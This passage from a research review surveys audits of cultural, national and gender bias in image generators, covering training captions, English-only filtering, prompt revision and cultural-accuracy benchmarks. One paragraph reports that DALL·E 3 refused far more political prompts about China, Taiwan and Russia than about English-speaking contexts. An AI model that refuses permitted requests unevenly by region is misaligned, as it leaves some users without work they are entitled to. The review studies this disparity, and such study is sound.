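Naming a country in the prompt raised the average score in the study by Basu and colleagues from 2.39 to 3.49, with a larger gain for DALL·E 2 (1.44 points) than for Stable Diffusion (0.75). However, the researchers requested a "typical" house or wedding, which encourages clichéd images, and raters might score these highly because they are easy to recognise.

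Reporters at the news site Rest of World tested Midjourney for national stereotypes in October 2023. They generated 3,000 pictures, 100 for each combination of six countries and five subjects (a person, a woman, a house, a street and a plate of food). Of the 100 pictures of "a Mexican person", 99 had a sombrero or a similar hat. Of the 100 of "an Indian person", 99 seemed to be men, nearly all of them over 60, and 92 wore a turban or something like it. Most of the Nigerian houses looked run-down. All 100 pictures of "an American person" included a flag, as did 84 of the 100 plates of American food. The wording of the prompts may have contributed to the flags. Naik and Nushi replaced adjectives such as "American" with "in the United States" in their own prompts because flags dominated the pictures.

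Even without a baseline, 99 sombreros in 100 pictures is clearly too many. Religion is harder to judge. The reporters noticed that Muslims, about 14% of India's population, seemed to be missing from the Indian pictures. But a picture can show that somebody is Muslim only through a marker such as a cap or headscarf, so Muslims would also seem to be missing if a model dressed everyone in T-shirts. A model can therefore score better on a count of markers just by adding more of them. Doyin Atewologun, a consultant who looked at the Nigerian pictures for Rest of World, said they lacked the country's religious variety and also objected to all the traditional dress. Both complaints are fair, but a single count can't measure both.

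According to the Online Journalism Awards' *How AI reduces the world to stereotypes*, the reporters put the full set of pictures online, so anyone can check how many show hats. The results apply only to Midjourney, though. AlgorithmWatch's *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others* reports that other developers had tried seriously to diversify their output but had not found an effective remedy.

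*ViSAGe* (Jha et al., 2024) covered many more nationalities. For each of 135 groups, it compared Stable Diffusion's default pictures with pictures from prompts that added a known stereotype of the group and pictures from prompts that added some other trait. For 121 groups, the default pictures were more similar to the stereotyped set, but the gaps were small. For Nigerians, the similarity was 0.93 to the stereotyped pictures and 0.90 to the others. The result is good evidence of a lean towards stereotypes for most nationalities, but not of a large one. Adding or changing a trait in the prompt also made less difference to pictures of people from the Global South (a loose name for the lower-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania).

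### Gender and skin tone in the founding audits

Most of these audits also counted men, women and skin tones. Those counts don't establish where the scenes are set, because a light-skinned woman in a kitchen could be in Texas, Tbilisi or São Paulo.

The audits agree on skin colour but not on gender. Naik and Nushi found that at least 70% of each model's pictures for the prompt "person" showed people who looked white. Bianchi and colleagues found that CLIP matched 99% of Stable Diffusion's software developers to white faces, while 56% of American developers are white. In Naik and Nushi's audit, 70% of DALL·E 2's "person" pictures showed men, but 66% of Stable Diffusion's showed women. Ghosh and Caliskan, however, found that Stable Diffusion's "person" most resembled a light-skinned Western man. Differences in prompts, versions and measures may explain the conflict. The results for occupations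 were clearer. Luccioni and colleagues found that only 20% of the automatic captions that mentioned a gender for DALL·E 2's workers mentioned women, compared with 47% women in American statistics for the same jobs.

OpenAI added safeguards to DALL·E 2 to vary the people in its pictures, but some regional bias remained. When Bianchi and colleagues asked for occupations, they got a range of skin tones and genders. Household objects still looked North American, though, and the houses behind "an African man" looked more worn than those behind "an American man". The people weren't always varied either. Naik and Nushi, who used the programming interface, got no Black workers for 72% of occupations, possibly because the safeguards didn't apply there.

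### What the 2026 audits find about places

Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDiv*, generated 160,000 pictures of ten everyday things, such as houses, cars and stoves, set in 16 countries. The paper appeared in February 2026, but the four models tested (Stable Diffusion 2.1, 3 and 3.5, and FLUX.1) date from 2022 to 2024. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model to answer questions about the pictures, such as what a house was made of, and to rate the wealth and upkeep shown from 1 to 5.

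The team turned the answers to each question into a diversity score:

score = (e^H − 1) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of possible answers and H is their entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of pictures with a given answer. The score is 0 if every picture has the same answer and 1 if all the answers are equally common. For example, 99% of the Egyptian houses in Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures were stone. If there were five possible materials and the other 1% were all brick, H would be 0.056 and the score about 0.01.

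A perfect score therefore means equal shares, which no real country has. The team also scored GeoDE, a collection of photographs of everyday objects taken by people around the world. On the appearance of objects, the photographs scored 0.60 and the generated pictures 0.44, so the models fall 0.56 short of a perfect score but only 0.16 short of real photographs. The photographs scored barely higher than the models on the spread of wealth, but much higher on upkeep, with 0.61 against an average of 0.34.

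Country differences were large. Pictures of India, Nigeria and Colombia averaged 2.31 for wealth, while those of Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the UK averaged 3.53. Dirt or gravel roads appeared in 77% of the pictures of cars in Nigeria, while paved roads appeared in 85% of those in the US. Some gap in average wealth would be accurate because these countries differ in income, so the narrow range within each country is better evidence of stereotyping. FLUX.1 reduced the visible gap between countries by making nearly everything look new, with an average of 4.73 out of 5 for upkeep. Stable Diffusion 2.1, the oldest of the four models, produced the most varied pictures overall.

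Gemini's wealth ratings correlated fairly well with those of local people (0.76), but the team couldn't find raters in Nigeria or Turkey, so nobody local checked the ratings for one of the countries that came out poorest. The 2023 study had the same gap.

*Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, August 2026) tests newer systems, including GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro, by comparing photos, storyboards and comics made from English and Korean prompts. Korean prompts sometimes produced Western backgrounds or people, old-fashioned East Asian scenery, or lettering that mixed Korean with English, Japanese or Chinese. These failures were especially common in the two older open models. The paper gives examples without counts, so it shows that such errors still occur but not how often.

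### What the 2026 audits find about people

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 as they stood on 28 January 2026. Each model generated 400 pictures for each of four nearly synonymous prompts, all followed by "photorealistic". Software labelled more than 96% of the 3,200 faces as white. It found no Black faces in Gemini's 1,600 pictures and 38 in GPT's. The two models skewed in opposite directions on gender.

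| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

GPT Image 1.5 would seem to produce mostly women if tested only with the word "someone", but the gender balance varied with the wording. The white default hardly changed. Race labels and skin tone are separate measurements, though. The software labeled nearly all of Gemini's faces white, yet they were darker than GPT's on all three skin-tone scales that Balestri used. Balestri thinks make-up and lighting explain part of the difference.

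*BiasIG* (2026), which tested eight open models, also reports weak racial diversity, but all except the oldest were fairly balanced by sex. As in 2023, the skew toward white faces recurs across audits, while the gender default depends on the model and the prompt. The rise from 70% white in 2023 to 96% in 2026 doesn't show a trend, because the prompts, models and labelling methods all differ.

Other audits test for stereotypes instead of counting faces. Park and colleagues wrote prompts that described two people without saying which of them had some trait or had caused some problem, then checked whether the picture gave the stereotyped answer. In photos, the four commercial models gave that answer 25.9% of the time on average. The rate was 9.6 percentage points higher in storyboards and 18.2 points higher in comics, where the models had to invent a plot and dialogue. The two open models scored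 close to zero, but only because they followed the prompts so poorly that their pictures rarely gave any answer.

Following prompts accurately doesn't prevent stereotypes either. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, wrote 1,831 short scenes, each linked to a recorded stereotype that the prompt left open, and had another model score the pictures from 0 to 5 for how stereotyped they were. GPT Image 2 followed the prompts best, with 99.6% of its pictures matching the text, but it also had the highest stereotype score, 3.49, compared with 3.16 to 3.39 for the other three models. A model can do both because a prompt that leaves out race gives it no instruction about race to follow. For example, all four models drew a white couple when the prompt described a woman in a wedding dress beside a groom.

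Dai and colleagues explicitly asked Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3, but not GPT Image 2, for pictures showing a stereotype or its opposite. Asking for the opposite helped only partly. When all three of Qwen-Image's default pictures for a scene showed the stereotype, its pictures matched 97% of requests for the stereotype and 54% of requests for the opposite.

*IMPLICIT-Bench* reports high scores partly because of how it selected its scenes. It started with 4,705 and kept those for which Qwen-Image already leaned towards the stereotype. About a third qualified according to one judging model, and more did when a judgement from either of two models was enough. The scores therefore don't estimate how often ordinary prompts produce stereotypes. They are also little evidence about geography, because only 35 scenes concerned nationality, and in at least 86% of the default pictures for those scenes,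 the judging models could identify neither of the nationalities in question.

### Causes, objections and real use

An audit can show that Midjourney drew 94 women for "an American person" without showing why. Two researchers gave Rest of World different explanations. One pointed to the many actresses, models and bloggers in American media, and the other to women in some cultures who keep their pictures off the internet. The count is consistent with both. Luccioni and colleagues point out that any of an image generator's several parts could also be responsible. To separate the causes, researchers have to vary the training data, the prompt language or the prompt revision while keeping the rest fixed.

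Counts also don't show whether the people portrayed would object, or to what. Basu and colleagues asked raters whether a picture resembled their surroundings, but a rater could say yes and still resent the picture. People may also object to things that no auditor thought to count. Siu Yan Ho, who studies Chinese food culture in Hong Kong, told Rest of World that the worst fault in Midjourney's pictures of Chinese meals was that they often showed three chopsticks, an odd number and therefore extremely unlucky. An audit that counted chopsticks as a sign of Chinese food would have marked those pictures as correct.

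Real users write longer prompts than auditors do. They ask, for example, for a poster for a particular bakery, in their own language, and try again if they dislike the result. The added detail may leave the model less to fill in, which would make default pictures less important than audits suggest. But someone who asks for a comic may get more stereotypes than an audit of photographs would predict. None of these audits had a sample of real prompts and the pictures people kept, which researchers would need to measure how often users receive a stereotyped picture.

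## Tracing the source: training data, prompt language and prompt revision

Researchers have tried to find where bias enters by counting the places that training captions mention, training similar models on different data, and comparing the prompt a user typed with the prompt the image generator received. The best evidence so far concerns prompt revision. The evidence on training images is also plentiful, but most of it is correlational.

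### Places in the training captions

LAION, the web collection behind early versions of Stable Diffusion, has no reliable record of where its pictures come from, so researchers rely on the captions. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) sampled English captions that mention any of 20 common things, such as a house, a road or a wedding dress. They took up to a million captions for each thing from each of three collections: Re-LAION (a cleaned version of LAION), DataComp and Conceptual Captions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash picked out the place names, compared them with a geographical database and chose a country, using the rest of the caption to tell the English Cambridge from the American one. On 5,000 hand-labelled captions, 91% of the countries it assigned were right, and it found 93% of those it should have found.

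The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the captions that named a place, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. How often a country appeared closely followed the size of its economy (a rank correlation of 0.82). In Re-LAION it followed population only weakly (0.26). These figures don't fully agree with the 2023 audit of default pictures by some of the same researchers, where scores rose with population and India did nearly as well as the United States. The two studies cover different countries, but caption counts clearly aren't enough to predict what a model will draw.

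More than half of the captions named no place, and for kitchens in Re-LAION the figure was 83%. These captions probably matter most for the default output, because a model learns from them what "kitchen" means when nobody mentions a country, but their origin is unknown. Somebody selling a house in Ohio has little reason to add "in the United States", while a traveller who photographs a kitchen in Morocco would probably name the country. The true share of American kitchens could therefore be higher than their share among captions that name a place.

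Simpler counts give odder results. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports that China was the country mentioned most often in an early version of LAION, although only 23% of the pictures with "China" in the caption showed a person. That study searched only for country names, so it would have missed an American caption that said just "Chicago". In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) searched five collections for nationalities, capitals and some other cities as well as country names. The United States came first in four of them, with between 14% and 21% of the captions they could match to a country. In Conceptual Captions, however, Iceland came first with 10.24%, just ahead of the United States with 9.99%. Basu and colleagues found that the United States and the United Kingdom came first in the same collection, though only among captions about their 20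 things. Iceland's lead may come from many landscape photographs or from a matching error. The link with the size of the economy is better supported, since it appears in both studies.

The places mentioned in captions vary greatly with the captions' language. South America accounts for 1.8% of the places in English captions but 26.4% of those in Re-LAION's Spanish captions. In Wikipedia captions, Nayeem and Rafiei found that the United States' share fell from 20.0% in English to 8.5% in a sample of French, German, Spanish and Japanese. The world's ten largest economies still accounted for 53.5% of that sample, so adding these languages mainly spread the mentions among rich countries.

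Basu and colleagues also compared real pictures from the training data with generated ones. They used Stable Diffusion 1.3, which learned from LAION's English captions, to generate 250 pictures for each combination of object and country. The real pictures were on average 2.7 times as varied. Most of the generated pictures looked plausible beside real ones from the same country, but together they covered almost none of the real range. The clearest example is cars in India, where the real photographs showed many kinds of car but the generated cars tended to be old and battered. A lack of modern Indian cars in the data can't explain that, so some of the narrowing must happen when the model learns from the pictures or generates new ones. Part of the difference in variety is less worrying, because the generated pictures were often close-ups, while the real ones showed objects in many settings.

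### Filtering the data to English

Developers often keep only the images with English captions. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this filtering by training otherwise similar models on three versions of one web collection. The first had only English captions, the second had captions in all languages, and the third had the same images as the second, with every caption machine-translated into English. The team used SigLIP models, which, like CLIP, match images with texts. Each model processed 10 billion image-caption pairs during training, and the team trained three copies on each version to check that the differences weren't due to chance.

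| Test | English only | All languages, translated | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming landmarks around the world | 43.84% | 49.46% | +5.62 |
| Naming household items in 63 countries (Dollar Street) | 48.52% | 49.96% | +1.44 |
| Naming everyday objects in six world regions (GeoDE) | 91.82% | 92.84% | +1.02 |
| Naming objects in mostly Western pictures (ImageNet) | 70.36% | 68.23% | −2.13 |
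| Finding the right caption for mostly Western pictures (COCO) | 59.28% | 54.00% | −5.28 |

The English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Iran for Toronto's CN Tower. It correctly named 29.9% of household items in the poorest homes, compared with 62.4% in the richest. Training on global data narrowed that gap from 32.5 to 27.4 percentage points.

The difference was larger when the team tested whether the models' image features held information about place. They gave a simple classifier up to 25 pictures from each country and had it guess which country other pictures came from. On GeoDE's photographs of everyday objects, it was right 23.24% of the time with features from the English-only model and 36.54% with features from the translated-data model. Evidently, a model can learn to recognise stoves from almost anywhere without learning much about how they differ between countries.

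The last two rows of the table help to explain why the English filter became standard. Developers usually report results on ImageNet and COCO, and the English-only model does better on both. A team that chose its data by those scores would keep the filter and see no sign of its drawbacks. Developers can also filter out other languages unintentionally. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) points out that they often use a model to select good image-text pairs, and that if this model is better at English, it will discard useful pairs in other languages.

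Pouget and colleagues also switched datasets partway through training. They conclude that a model trained first on English data stays behind on cultural tests even after further training on global data. Their landmark scores support this less clearly, since a model that spent two thirds of its training on English data and the rest on global data reached 49.22%, almost the same as one trained on global data throughout. However, its ImageNet score fell to 68.36%. The advantage of starting with global data was a better balance between the two kinds of test.

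None of these models generates images. Their mistakes could affect an image generator in the same ways as CLIP's, but testing this directly would require training the same generator with and without the English filter.

### Cultural content in text for language models

Language models write many of the captions and revised prompts in an image system, so their training affects pictures as well as text. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to tag 5.6 million items from ten datasets by cultural content, subject, task and place. An arithmetic problem about the cost of an Indian wedding in rupees counted as cultural, but a quadratic equation did not. The table shows one widely used dataset for each stage of training. Alignment data teaches a model which answers people prefer, and reasoning data is mostly problems to solve step by step.

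| Stage | Dataset | Items tagged | Cultural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 860,000 | 64.99% |
| Instruction tuning | Dolci Instruct | 1.51 million | 12.06% |
| Alignment | UltraFeedback | 61,900 | 17.89% |
| Reasoning | OpenThoughts | 110,000 | 0.76% |

Sahu and colleagues' overall percentages show more cultural content in the alignment data than in the instruction data, although they write that it has less and describe a decline at every stage. The reversal comes from the mix of subjects and is an example of Simpson's paradox. Within 7 of the 11 subjects, the alignment data is less cultural. In the humanities and arts, for example, the cultural share falls from 49.02% to 35.70%. But maths, very little of which is cultural, makes up 42% of the instruction data and only 4% of the alignment data. If the alignment data had the same mix of subjects as the instruction data, only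 about 10% of it would be cultural.

The subject mix also accounts for most of the drop at the reasoning stage, since 89% of OpenThoughts is maths. The 0.76% figure mainly reflects what developers chose to train for.

The drop after pretraining is probably real, but the comparison exaggerates it. The team tagged whole documents for pretraining but only the users' prompts for the later stages, and a long web page is more likely to mention a festival than a one-line question. They also sampled 10,000 documents from most languages regardless of size, so small languages count for more than in actual training. Human annotators agreed only moderately on which items were cultural, with alphas from 0.24 to 0.57 depending on the language. That is too much disagreement to draw conclusions from the difference between 12% and 18%, though it can't explain a fall from 65% to under 1%.

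Later training stages can contain more cultural material than this. Volunteers around the world wrote the prompts in the Aya Dataset, which is also for instruction tuning, and 68% of those prompts are cultural. Adding languages to a dataset increased the number of places represented, but the share of cultural material soon stopped rising.

Sahu and colleagues then tried to use their tags to improve a small language model with 3.35 billion parameters. They first took an instruction-tuned version and trained it further on cultural items only. Its score on NormAd, which tests whether a model can judge if behaviour in a short story is acceptable in a given country, rose by 0.2 points, and its maths score fell by 5.

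The second attempt, which trained the pretrained model on all the instruction data with the tags written into the prompts and answers, did better. Compared with training on the same data without tags, it raised the NormAd score from 65.4% to 73.4% and the score on BBQ, a test for reliance on stereotypes, by 6 points. The score on BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge about different countries, fell by 1 point. The NormAd gain appeared only when the model answered straight away. When it reasoned step by step in the same set of languages, the tags lowered its score from 68.6% to 64.7%.

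The experiment in *The Culture Funnel* doesn't test the claim in its subtitle, "You Can't Align What isn't in the Data". Both models in the second comparison were trained on the same cultural items, so the gain came from labelling them. Testing the funnel would mean removing cultural items at one stage, or adding new ones, and measuring the effect on the model.

### The language of the prompt

A prompt in another language could change a picture because the model learned from different images in that language, or because it understands the language less well. *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) reports one such effect. Measuring the effect in commercial systems is harder, because they may translate the prompt before it reaches the image generator. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman,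 Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) sent prompts in 15 languages to three systems. DALL·E 3 and Imagen 4 translated every prompt into English before generating an image, while GPT Image 1.5 left just over half of its revised prompts in a language other than English. In DALL·E 3 and Imagen 4, any effect of the prompt's language must therefore come from the language model that translates and rewrites the prompt.

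To separate language from revision, Urman and colleagues ran a small experiment on Switzerland with two open image models that don't revise prompts, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. They used 280 everyday prompts in three forms:

1. translated into German, French or Italian
2. in English with "in Switzerland" added
3. the English version after GPT Image's language model had revised it

Another model described each picture, and the team compared the descriptions. The difference between the first and second forms shows the effect of language, and the difference between the second and third shows the effect of revision.

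Translating and revising the prompts both changed the pictures, but in different ways. The words that distinguished pictures from translated prompts, such as "billboard", "shrine" and "stovetop", had little to do with Switzerland. Revision introduced "lederhosen" and "fondue". The lederhosen recall the Gemini picture that divided Swiss evaluators in the study by Kiden and colleagues. Revision may be one way such a mistake arises, although Gemini is a different system. The effect of language is harder to interpret because the team didn't remove pictures where the image model had misunderstood the German, French or Italian. A shrine may therefore reflect poor comprehension rather than different associations with Switzerland.

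### What prompt revision adds

The main study by Urman and colleagues used the same 280 prompts, which cover 14 areas of life such as housing, politics and holidays. Each prompt had an English version that named no place, such as "a living room". The team then translated each prompt and added a place, as in "a living room in Italy" written in Italian. They did this for 31 "contexts", each pairing a language with a country or region, so Switzerland appears in German, French and Italian. Including the English originals, there were 8,960 prompts.

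The researchers collected revised prompts from DALL·E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT Image 1.5 in April 2026. For GPT Image 1.5, they chose a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, to revise the prompts, so those results may differ from what people get in ChatGPT.

Some of the revisions added clichéd local details. For "an opposition politician in Australia", DALL·E 3's revised prompt put the politician in front of the Sydney Opera House with a koala in the foreground. GPT Image added a street of "snow-dusted buildings" to a prompt for a lawyer in Finland. Prompts that didn't name a place changed too. DALL·E 3 turned "a family" into a picnic with an East Asian mother, a white father and three children, each of a different ethnicity.

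**Markedness.** Linguists call a category unmarked when people treat it as normal and leave it unsaid. To measure this, the team turned two revised prompts into embeddings, one from the version without a place (a) and one from the version with a place (b), and calculated:

markedness = 1 − cos(a, b)

If the cosine similarity is 0.70, the markedness is 0.30. The United States had the lowest average markedness in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), followed by the United Kingdom (0.24 to 0.35) and then Germany. Finland in Finnish had the highest, up to 0.47 with DALL·E 3, and contexts in the Middle East and North Africa were nearly as high.

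A living room in Finland should differ somewhat from one with no location specified, so a high score isn't a fault in itself. The more important result is that the American version differs least. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the American and British prompts were in English, like the baseline, while the Finnish prompts changed both the place and the language. Some of Finland's score may come from translation.

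**Flattening.** The second score measures whether the reviser adds the same few words whatever the subject. The team listed the words that revision had added for each context, leaving out place names. They then used a standard weighting called TF-IDF to find distinctive words, meaning those that are common for one context and rare for the others. Prevalence is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive. Spread is the share of prompts that gained at least one of the ten most distinctive words. The score is their average:

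flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Suppose 18% of the words added for a country are distinctive, and 90% of its prompts gain at least one of the top ten. The country's score is then (0.18 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.54.

Finland and Switzerland have roughly this profile. Finland in Swedish reached 0.55 with GPT Image, and all three Swiss contexts scored above 0.48 in every system. Only 15% to 22% of the words added for these contexts were distinctive, but the top ten appeared in 77% to 96% of prompts. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest averages.

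The choice of average affects this ranking. The ordinary average favours lopsided pairs of numbers, although Urman and colleagues write that they chose it to penalise them. A geometric mean, which is the square root of the product, would give the example above only 0.40. A country with a prevalence of 0.40 and a spread of 0.60 would score 0.50 by their method and 0.49 by the geometric mean, so the two countries would swap places. The high scores for Finland and Switzerland come almost entirely from spread. Spread is arguably the better measure of flattening anyway, since snow in nearly every picture of Finland is a problem however varied the rest of the vocabulary is.

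The table gives the three most distinctive words for five of the contexts.

| Context | DALL·E 3 | GPT Image 1.5 | Imagen 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt (Arabic) | pyramid, palm, sphinx | pyramid, palm, Arab | pyramid, koshary (a rice and lentil dish), palm |
| Finland (Finnish) | winter, snow, lake | Nordic, snowy, winter | pine, Nordic, snow |
| Mexico (Spanish) | cactus, mariachi, sombrero | papel picado (cut-paper banners), talavera (painted pottery) | papel picado, mariachi |
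| Switzerland (German) | Alps, chalet, Alpine | Alps, Alpine, mountain | Alps, chalet, snow |
| United States (English) | skyscraper, suburban, eagle | suburban, porch, autumn | cab, suburban, brownstone |

These results don't divide neatly between Western and non-Western countries. The revisers reduced Finland and Switzerland, both rich and European, to a few images more thoroughly than they did Romania. Several Arabic-speaking contexts were highly marked but only moderately flattened. A country's tourist image may matter as much as its distance from the West. The scores also don't measure how much a cliché hurts. Many Swiss people would probably mind being shown with a chalet less than people elsewhere mind being shown as poor.

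The choice of contexts limits the ranking too. Cameroon is the only country from sub-Saharan Africa, and Mexico is the only one from Latin America. Switzerland and Finland together account for five of the 31 contexts. A word counts as distinctive only in comparison with the other contexts, so a different list of countries would change the scores.

### Does revision change the picture?

Adding snow to a revised prompt matters only if snow then appears in the picture. Across all three systems, between 33% and 46% of the words that best distinguished a context's pictures were also among the most distinctive words in its revised prompts. This overlap could be a coincidence, since an image generator might add snow to a picture of Finland even if the prompt didn't mention it.

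Urman and colleagues therefore gave both the original prompts and GPT Image's revised versions to SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. They used the English prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. Each pair of pictures came from the same model with the same settings, so a consistent difference between them must come from the revision.

Prompt revision made the clichés more common. The share of Flux's British pictures with a Union Jack in the description rose from about 12% to 40%, and SDXL's share rose from about 2% to 18%. Deserts appeared in none of Flux's Australian pictures before revision and in 14% after. The share of Flux's American pictures described as "suburban" rose from 1.8% to 12.9%. India was a partial exception, because both models already drew clichés such as bindis and dhotis from the plain prompts. Revision added others, including marigolds and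 the Taj Mahal.

These word counts are better evidence of stereotyping than the overall distance between pictures. With Flux, revision moved the American pictures further from the default than it moved the Indian ones. Longer prompts tend to change a picture in many ways, so a larger distance isn't a sign of a stronger stereotype.

The experiment is good evidence that revised prompts can cause stereotyped pictures. But it covers four contexts in English, plus the smaller test on Switzerland, and only one of the three revisers. It also used SDXL and Flux, which aren't the image generators that OpenAI and Google use. Nobody has shown by experiment how much prompt revision contributes to the snow in Imagen's pictures of Finland or the pyramids in its pictures of Egypt.

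An audit of only the finished pictures would miss regional differences in how often models refuse prompts. DALL·E 3 refused 72% of the political prompts about mainland China, 66% of those about Taiwan and 50% of those about Russia written in Russian, but under 17% of those for any English-speaking context. GPT Image refused fewer prompts, and more evenly across contexts, while Imagen refused none.

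### Traditional dress in the picture, the score and the revision

In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) found a cultural pattern at several steps of the same system, DALL·E 3. In February 2025, Alsudais used it to draw two scenes for each of 208 countries: a couple cooking at home and a group playing football in a public park. Alsudais then labelled each picture by whether anyone wore traditional dress, and the football pictures also by whether anyone wore clothes that would be impractical for the game.

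Traditional dress appeared in 52.88% of the cooking pictures and 27.4% of the football pictures. In 17.31% of the football pictures, somebody was playing in unsuitable clothes. Traditional dress appeared in 81% of the football pictures for the Middle East and North Africa, 34% for sub-Saharan Africa, the next highest region, and none for North America. An earlier set from June 2024, covering 114 countries, gave similar results. The study has one picture per country and scene, so it can be used to compare regions but provides little evidence about individual countries such as Jordan or Chad.

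The revised prompts offer a partial explanation. DALL·E 3's reviser added the word "traditional" to 88.46% of the cooking prompts and only 4.33% of the football prompts, which matches the scene with more traditional dress. But the word often described the food. The revised prompt for Saudi Arabia mentioned both traditional attire and a traditional dish. If the word were the only cause, far fewer football images would show robes. Other phrases in the revised prompts may have contributed, such as an instruction that players' clothes should reflect "their cultural context". The image generator may also have added traditional dress by itself. Alsudais didn't generate the same scenes from unrevised prompts, so the study can't separate the reviser's effect from the generator's.

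Alsudais also tested whether models that score how well a picture matches its prompt would detect the problem. CLIP, a similar model called ALIGN, and GPT-4.1 mini all gave the cooking pictures higher average scores when somebody wore traditional dress, although the original prompt didn't specify it. GPT-4.1 mini's averages were 85.3 with traditional dress and 76.4 without.

A likely reason is that a couple in T-shirts could be from anywhere, while robes are evidence that the picture shows the right country. When Alsudais removed the country from the text, GPT-4.1 mini no longer showed a significant preference, and ALIGN favoured the pictures without traditional dress. CLIP still favoured traditional dress, which this explanation doesn't account for. For the football pictures, the models showed no consistent preference when the prompt named a country.

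This preference could also affect training, since GPT-4.1-mini was the grader when *Lens* was tuned. The *Lens* team gave it different instructions from those Alsudais used, so the preference may not have carried over. If it did, the tuning would have rewarded *Lens* for putting people in traditional dress whenever a prompt named their country.

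## Benchmarks of cultural accuracy in images and video

A jebena is the clay pot in which Ethiopians brew coffee, and DALL·E 3 struggles to draw one. Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *CuRe*, asked it for several kinds of pottery. It drew Indian diyas, which are small clay oil lamps, correctly every time, but its pictures for "jebena, from Ethiopia" didn't look like pottery at all. Anyone who owns a jebena could spot the mistake. To compare how often different models make such mistakes, researchers need a benchmark, and most benchmarks of cultural accuracy work in five steps:

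1. The researchers list things that belong to particular cultures, such as the jebena.
2. They put each name into a fixed sentence, such as "a photo of a jebena from Ethiopia", and send it to every model.
3. They collect something to compare the pictures with, usually photographs of real jebenas or questions such as "Does the pot have a narrow neck?"
4. Software scores each picture against the photographs, the questions or the prompt.
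5. Ethiopians rate some of the pictures, and the researchers check whether the software's scores agree with theirs.

### Choosing what to test

*On the Cultural Gap in Text-to-Image Generation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, first released in 2023) introduced C3, one of the first of these benchmarks, which covered only China. GPT-4 wrote captions likely to cause errors in a model trained on English data, such as one describing a dragon dance at the opening of a Chinese restaurant. Human raters gave at least 3 out of 5 to 57% of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from 500 of these captions, compared with 78% of its images from ordinary captions. The comparison probably overstates the cultural gap, because the C3 captions averaged 29 words and 11 objects, while the ordinary ones averaged 10 words and 4 objects, and an old model has difficulty drawing many objects whatever the culture.

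Later teams used longer and more systematic lists. *Beyond Aesthetics* (Kannen, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) built CUBE from Wikidata, a public database of linked facts. The team started from a general entry such as "dish", followed the links to narrower entries, and kept those with a country of origin. "Bread" has no country of origin, so the search continued down to filone, an Italian loaf. GPT-4 Turbo then removed errors and added missing items, and the resulting list had about 300,000 entries. The team chose 1,000 well-known ones for people to rate, using the number of Google results within each country as a rough measure of fame. *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens* (Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues, 2025) compiled 50 buildings, 50 garments and 50 foods for each of ten countries. CuRe covers far more countries but averages fewer than five items for each, too few to compare countries.

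For *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) based their prompts on customs instead of objects. They used GPT-4o to turn statements from the Cultural Atlas, an educational reference work, into scenes. For example, the statement that some Indians greet elders by touching their feet became "Grandchildren touching grandfather's feet at an Indian temple". Three people from the relevant country checked each prompt, and the team kept it if at least two approved. For *Exposing Blindspots*, Seo, Choi and colleagues (2026) chose 36 everyday subjects, such as a house, a snack or a doctor. For each subject, they wrote a traditional prompt, a modern prompt and one that didn't specify an era.

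| Benchmark | Countries | Subjects | Size | Models that people rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | 1 | Chinese scenes | 500 prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
| CUBE | 8 | Food, landmarks, art and clothing | 1,000 prompts | Imagen 2, Stable Diffusion XL |
| CULTDIFF | 10 | Buildings, clothing, food | 1,500 prompts | Stable Diffusion XL and 3 Medium, FLUX.1 |
| CuRe | 64 | Food, art, fashion, architecture, celebrations, people | 300 items | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Large, FLUX.1 |
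| CulturalFrames | 10 | Greetings, etiquette, family, religion, important dates | 983 prompts | GPT-Image, Imagen 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1 |
| Seo and colleagues | 6 | 36 everyday subjects | Three prompts per subject and country | Five open image editors |

The newest models in the table date from 2025, so these benchmarks say nothing about GPT Image 2, which the audits of 2026 tested.

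### Awareness: drawing a named thing correctly

Kannen and colleagues divide a model's cultural competence into awareness and diversity. Awareness is the ability to draw a particular thing named in the prompt. To measure it, they showed people pictures of their own country's food, landmarks and art. The raters scored each picture from 1 to 5 on how closely it matched the description and on how realistic it looked.

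Both models scored poorly on faithfulness. Averaged over the eight countries, Imagen 2 scored 2.6 for food and 3.1 for both landmarks and art, while Stable Diffusion XL scored about 2.3 for food and 2.7 for both landmarks and art. The lowest score was 1.5, for Stable Diffusion XL's images of Brazilian food.

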